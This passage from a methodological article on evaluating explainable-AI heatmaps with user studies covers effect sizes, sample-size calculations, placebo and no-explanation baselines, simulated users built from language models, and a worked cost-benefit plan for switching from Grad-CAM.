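The experiment allows a rough conversion from explanation correctness to human accuracy. Between 100% and 70%, accuracy fell by 14.6 points while correctness fell by 30, so each point of correctness was worth on average

$$\frac{14.6}{30}\approx0.49$$

points of accuracy. If the relationship in this range is a straight line, which is an assumption and not a finding, a gap of two points in correctness changes accuracy by about one point. The last column of the next table shows how many people an ordinary two-sided test would need to detect each change with 80% power. It uses a standard deviation of 21 points, which is typical of the top two groups.

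| Gap in correctness (points) | Expected change in accuracy (points) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 7,300 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1,170 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 290 |
| 15 | 7.3 | 130 |
| 30 | 14.6 | 33 |

With 50 people per group, such a study could reliably detect only gaps of about 24 points or more. A user study of ordinary size that compares methods two points apart will therefore almost certainly find no difference, even if correctness matters as much as it did here.

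The first row is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the drop from 100% to 70% runs from 7.0 to 22.2 points, so a two-point gap could mean a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 points of accuracy. Detecting it would require from about 32,000 down to 3,200 people per group. The required number also depends on the spread of scores. With the smaller standard deviation of the 70% group, a one-point change would require about 2,800 people per group instead of 7,300.

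A threshold would make a bigger difference. Suppose people lost all 14.6 points of accuracy between 80% and 75% correctness and none elsewhere. A two-point gap in correctness within that range would then lower accuracy by almost six points, which a study with about 200 people per group could detect. Two methods at 95% and 93% would be equally useful. To predict the effect of a gap, a developer would need to know where both methods are on the scale, and Baer and colleagues say the position of current methods is unclear.

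The conversion also applies only to overlap with a known region, so a difference of 0.02 in insertion or deletion scores is not a two-point difference in correctness measured by overlap. Baer and colleagues avoided such metrics because they could not set them to exact levels. It is not yet known whether these metrics measure the same property as overlap does.

### How far the results extend

Every error in this experiment was a single highlight shifted sideways. Real methods also scatter importance over irrelevant areas, miss one of several relevant features, or highlight the edges of objects regardless of what the classifier relies on. People might ignore scattered dots that lower a score by 15 points but be misled by a neat highlight in the wrong place that lowers it by the same amount. Another experiment could compare how people perform with different kinds of error that lower the score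 equally.

The decision rule was also simple, with one decisive feature, and the curves had no real-world meaning for the participants. In a photograph of a dog, people may recognize that a slightly misplaced highlight is meant for the head, which could make them more tolerant of small errors than the participants were here.

Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmaps in the 70% and 55% groups were useless or harmful. People without any heatmap would probably have scored near 50% too, because the researchers had made the feature hard to find. In that case, the poorer heatmaps added little. But they may also have distracted some people from peaks they would otherwise have noticed. The architecture experiment included people who received advice without an explanation. They were 4.6 points less accurate than people with correct explanations and 1.9 points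 more accurate than people with incorrect ones, though the 1.9-point difference was not significant. On that task, the estimated benefit of a correct explanation was larger than the estimated harm from an incorrect one.

Finally, the simulated AI never made a mistake, so a correct explanation was always right about both the AI and the task. With a real classifier, an explanation can accurately show that the AI decided for a bad reason, or make a wrong decision look convincing. In the bird study, Morrison and colleagues looked at cases where participants who knew a lot about birds had identified a bird correctly before the AI gave them wrong advice. These experts kept their right answer 57% of the time when the example pictures did not match the AI's suggestion, but only 29% when they did. Explanations that were more correct, in the sense of matching the AI's output, made the experts' decisions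 worse in these cases. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether more correct explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes or make people more likely to accept those mistakes.

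## How can two nearly equal methods be compared with users?

A few hundred people can be enough to compare two nearly equal methods if researchers test inputs where the explanations differ, let each participant use both methods, and spread the questions over many inputs. Each choice has a drawback, and some change the research question.

### Testing where the methods disagree

Suppose two methods' heatmaps look different on one picture in five, and on those pictures the better method makes people five points more accurate. Averaged over all pictures, its advantage is one point. Detecting an effect a fifth as large requires 25 times as many people. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points, a study would need about 880 people per group to detect the one-point advantage, compared with 35 for the five-point advantage.

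A study of the selected pictures shows how much the choice of method matters when users can see a difference. To estimate the effect in everyday use, researchers multiply the measured effect by the share of pictures like these, here 0.2. This assumes that the methods perform equally on all other pictures, which is plausible if users judge each picture separately. It is less plausible if users are learning how the classifier works, because every explanation can affect what they learn. A test full of unusual pictures could also make people more suspicious of the classifier than usual.

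Researchers should choose the pictures by comparing the heatmaps alone, before they have any results from users. For example, they could take the pictures where the hottest fifths of the two heatmaps overlap least, then check that a few people can tell the heatmaps apart. Picking pictures where the new method looks more sensible would bias the study in that method's favour.

### Letting each person use both methods

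If each participant uses both methods, differences in ability between people largely cancel out. The table shows how many people a study needs in total to detect a three-point difference at an average accuracy of 72.5%, with 30 questions per method.

| Spread of true accuracy between people (SD) | Each person uses one method | Each person uses both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 232 | 116 |
| 6 points | 358 | 116 |
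| 10 points | 580 | 116 |

People who use both methods answer 60 questions instead of 30. If everyone is equally able, the study still needs about 7,000 answers. If ability has a spread of 10 points, having each person use both methods reduces the number of answers needed from 17,400 to about 7,000. The last column assumes that the better method helps everyone equally, and the study needs more people if it doesn't.

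When each participant uses both methods, the main risk is carry-over from the first to the second. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, point out that people may improve with practice or get tired. Having half the participants start with each method balances these effects, but it doesn't help if one method teaches people more than the other. Suppose people score 80% with method A and 70% with method B, but those who start with A learn enough from it to score 78% with B. B's average rises to 74%, and A's measured advantage shrinks from ten points to six.

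Giving each person only one method is safer for tasks that depend on learning, such as forward simulation. Researchers can still reduce noise by testing everyone beforehand and adjusting for those scores. If the first scores correlate at 0.6 with the final ones, this adjustment cuts the required sample by about a third.

### Asking more questions about more inputs

In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) had 139 people each use six kinds of explanation. Participants judged whether a classifier's prediction was right from a picture, its true label and an explanation, without seeing the prediction. They judged correctly 69.8% of the time with simple confidence scores and between 53.2% and 60.3% with the five heatmap methods.

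Each person answered only four questions per method, so individual scores were very noisy. The published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 22 points, which makes the smallest detectable difference between two methods about seven points. That difference would have been about four points if the same people had answered their 24 questions with two methods instead of six.

Average accuracy also hid a large difference between the methods. When the classifier was right, participants recognised this 78% of the time with Grad-CAM and 34% with SHAP. When it was wrong, they did so 42% of the time with Grad-CAM and 78% with SHAP. The test contained equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so these differences nearly cancelled out, and the methods' average scores were less than five points apart. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions.

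The number of different inputs matters as well as the number of answers. Suppose method A's advantage varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 10 points. With only 30 pictures, a study's minimum detectable effect for pictures in general is about 5.1 points, even with unlimited participants. With 300 pictures, it falls to 1.6 points.

To account for both sources of variation, researchers can treat people and inputs as random effects, meaning as samples from larger populations. For person $i$ and input $j$, a suitable model is

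$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{correct}_{ij})=\beta_0+\beta_1 m_{ij}+u_i+v_j+w_j m_{ij}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 for method A and 0 for method B, $u_i$ is person $i$'s ability and $v_j$ is how easy input $j$ is. Method A's average advantage is $\beta_1$, and $w_j$ is how much its advantage on input $j$ differs from that average. Without $w_j$, researchers can mistake a quirk of a few inputs for a general difference between the methods. To estimate $w_j$, researchers have to prepare more inputs, and the model may be hard to fit if each input gets only a few answers.

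### Anchors for the scale

A one-point gap in user accuracy between two methods is easier to interpret if we know how much any explanation could help. Suppose people are right 60% of the time without an explanation and 80% with one known to be correct. The gap is then a twentieth of the possible benefit. But if the correct explanation raises accuracy only to 61%, one method can hardly help more than another on that task.

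The range needs three anchors: no explanation, a placebo and a known correct explanation. A placebo looks like an explanation but contains no useful information, so it shows how much of a benefit comes from merely seeing an explanation. The position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies and reported that most user studies lack features such as a baseline or placebo explanations.

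Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested placebo explanations on 189 people who had to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits. After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best answer. One group got no explanation. Another got a placebo, for example that filing at 70 would bring the person in the scenario the most benefits in the long run. The third group got a useful explanation, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more scenarios without help.

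| Explanation during practice (63 people each) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Useful reason | 2.52 |

People who had seen useful reasons made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but their difference from the group without explanations was not significant (p = 0.07). They earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either group. A comparison based only on ratings would not have detected this benefit. Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent for the placebo and the useful reasons, within half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants didn't rate the useful reasons significantly higher than the placebo for explanatory power, although the study couldn't show that those ratings were equivalent.

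Shymanski and colleagues also concluded that the placebo and no explanation led to equivalent errors, using a margin of half a year. That margin is generous, because the useful reasons reduced the average error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation. With a margin of 0.35 years, they could not have concluded that the two were equivalent (p ≈ 0.17), so the placebo may have done some harm.

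In their chess experiment, useful explanations similarly led to better test scores than placebos, but not significantly better than no explanation. A study that compares a new method only with a placebo can therefore make the method look more helpful than it is, which is a good reason to include a no-explanation condition too.

A placebo heatmap is harder to make than a placebo sentence, because any highlighted area suggests that the classifier used it. A random heatmap may mislead people, and Shymanski and colleagues consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. A salient-object map looks more plausible but can help people find the object. Researchers should at least match the placebo's colours and smoothness to those of the real heatmaps.

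Researchers can use a known correct heatmap only if they know what the model relies on, for example because they trained it to use a planted clue. Each anchor also takes participants or questions away from the main comparison, but the anchor groups can be small if the differences between them are large.

### Changing one property in steps

Researchers can change one property of an explanation at a time, as Baer and colleagues did with correctness, to find out which property a developer should improve. A comparison of two complete methods, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, doesn't show this. When they do compare complete methods, researchers could draw both methods' heatmaps in the same style to test whether a difference comes from the regions a method selects or from how it displays them.

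Testing several widely spaced levels of correctness can also give a more precise estimate of the effect of a small gap. Suppose 200 people are divided equally between explanations that are 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% correct, and individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 21 points. Fitting a straight line to the results would estimate the effect of a two-point gap in correctness with a standard error of about 0.27 points of accuracy. Directly comparing explanations that are 100% and 98% correct, with 100 people each, would give a standard error of 3.0 points.

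The extra precision depends on the effect being linear, which it would not be if there were a threshold. The result also applies only to the property the researchers changed, so it can't show which of two complete methods is better.

### Simulated users as a cheap screen

Before recruiting people, researchers can test explanations on a computer model that stands in for the user. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a separate model on the information that participants would see and measured how well it did the same task. One task was to predict whether the output of the model being explained would rise if a particular feature increased. They also gave this task to 20 people per condition.

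| Explanation | Simulated user, 16 training examples | Simulated user, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

A GAM is a model whose structure shows how each feature affects the output. The simulation correctly identified LIME as by far the most useful explanation for this task. But the order of the other three reversed when the simulated user got more training, and people's scores for those three did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between simulated users may not carry over to people.

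Language models can replace the specially trained model. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one human study with seven of them. The best two reproduced six of the study's nine statistical outcomes. The models did best on questions about the AI's predictions and worst on people's confidence.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 language models with 216 people who rated explanations for film recommendations. The models ranked the explanations somewhat like the people did, but their ratings agreed poorly with the people's ratings. Neither the people nor the models reliably noticed factual errors.

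In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, the broadest test so far, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five human studies for 14 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human results. This is limited evidence of agreement, because three of the studies ranked only three conditions, and half of all random orderings of three would give a correlation of at least 0.5. In a fourth study, on advice to rejected loan applicants, they checked only whether the models, like people, were less willing to follow costlier advice. Newer and larger models weren't consistently better. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.88, GPT-5.5 0.71 and Claude 4.8 Opus 0.61.

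Kenny and colleagues also explain why near-ties are difficult. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be people's average scores with the two methods, and let $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ be the simulation's errors in estimating them. The simulation is certain to get the order right if

$$|\epsilon_A-\epsilon_B|<|\mu_A-\mu_B|$$

If people do one point better with method A, but the simulation overrates B by three points relative to A, B will appear to be two points ahead. Simulating 10,000 users instead of 100 would only make the wrong answer look more certain. In 26 comparisons, the models were more likely to reproduce the human order when people's scores differed more, with a correlation of 0.54.

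Simulated users are useful for finding confusing instructions and discarding clearly inferior methods, but they can't yet show which of two nearly equal methods is better for people. A workflow on AIhub similarly recommends narrowing the field with cheaper, noisier tests before a study with real users.

### Pooling studies

Several small studies of the same two methods can together detect a difference too small for any one of them to detect alone. The usual approach is to average their results, weighted by one over each study's squared standard error. The comparison of Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet had a standard error of about 1.9 points. Ten studies of that size would have a combined standard error of 0.6 points and a minimum detectable effect of 1.7 points. If the true difference varied between studies with a standard deviation of one point, the minimum detectable effect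 would rise to 1.9 points.

Pooling results across studies works only if the studies measure the same outcome on similar tasks and researchers publish all of them, including those that find no difference. An average over loan decisions and bird photographs may not apply to either task. Several groups could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on shared materials and one analysis before they start, though they would have less freedom to design their own tasks.

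### Better user studies or better metrics?

Pičulin and colleagues argue that explainable AI can't advance without better user studies. They want higher methodological standards, more recognition for good studies and less reliance on functional metrics. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about metrics. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, they propose that researchers validate each metric as a predictor of human performance on one task. A faithfulness score might then be valid for finding faults in a model but not for deciding whether to accept its advice.

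One study used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The study also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

The two positions are largely compatible, because researchers need good user studies to validate a metric. Moshkovitz and colleagues also say that validated metrics can't fully replace tests with people. The metrics would save the most effort when developers compare many methods on the same task. But their predictions would have to be very accurate to separate near-ties. If a metric predicts people's accuracy with each method to within about two points, and the errors are independent, it predicts the difference between two methods only to within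 about 2.8 points. Such a metric could rule out a poor method but couldn't reliably show which of two methods is better when they differ by one point.

### A worked plan for one comparison

Suppose reviewers use Grad-CAM heatmaps to check whether a classifier has labelled photographs correctly, and a developer is considering a new method. Switching would cost $20,000. The reviewers will make 100,000 decisions, and each mistake costs $20, so the switch pays for itself if their accuracy rises by at least one percentage point.

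The true gain is probably smaller. Haag's meta-analysis suggests that adding an explanation to AI advice improves accuracy by about 0.7 points, and the new method might add another half of that, roughly 0.4 points. The study should therefore be able to show that a gain is too small to justify switching methods.

The heatmaps differ visibly on 20% of the photographs. If the methods perform equally on the rest, the one-point margin becomes five points on these photographs, and the expected gain becomes two points. The developer randomly selects 400 of the photographs whose heatmaps differ, which preserves their mix of right and wrong labels. Each participant judges 40 photographs in random order, 20 with each method. Nobody sees the same photograph twice, and each photograph appears equally often with both methods.

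**Sample.** We assume that the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 points, mostly from luck, and that the new method's advantage varies by 10 points between photographs. With 200 people, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{200}+\frac{10^2}{400}}\approx1.2$$

points. If the true gain is two points, the study has about an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of five. Another 50 people see no heatmap and 50 see a placebo, so the study needs 300 people. At $8.50 each, the rate in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, they cost $2,550. A conventional study with separate groups and ordinary photographs would need about 1,900 people per group and cost over $30,000, more than the switch itself.

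**Decision.** The developer fixes these rules in advance, using the 90% confidence interval for the new method's gain on the selected photographs:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The interval lies entirely above 5 points | Switch to the new method |
| The interval lies entirely below 5 points | Keep Grad-CAM, even if the new method is significantly better |
| The interval includes 5 points | Follow the best estimate, or test more people if the possible savings justify it |
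| Neither method does better than no heatmap | Consider a larger study on removing the heatmaps |

If the heatmaps differed visibly on only 2% of photographs, the new method would need a 50-point advantage on those photographs to be worth adopting. In that case, the developer should keep Grad-CAM without running a study.

An $850 pilot with 100 people could also make the main study unnecessary. The developer trains a second classifier to rely on a planted clue, such as a coloured tag, then shows correct heatmaps to half of the participants and no heatmaps to the other half. If the pilot rules out a benefit of five points even from correct heatmaps, the new method is very unlikely to reach the margin, unless Grad-CAM is misleading the reviewers.
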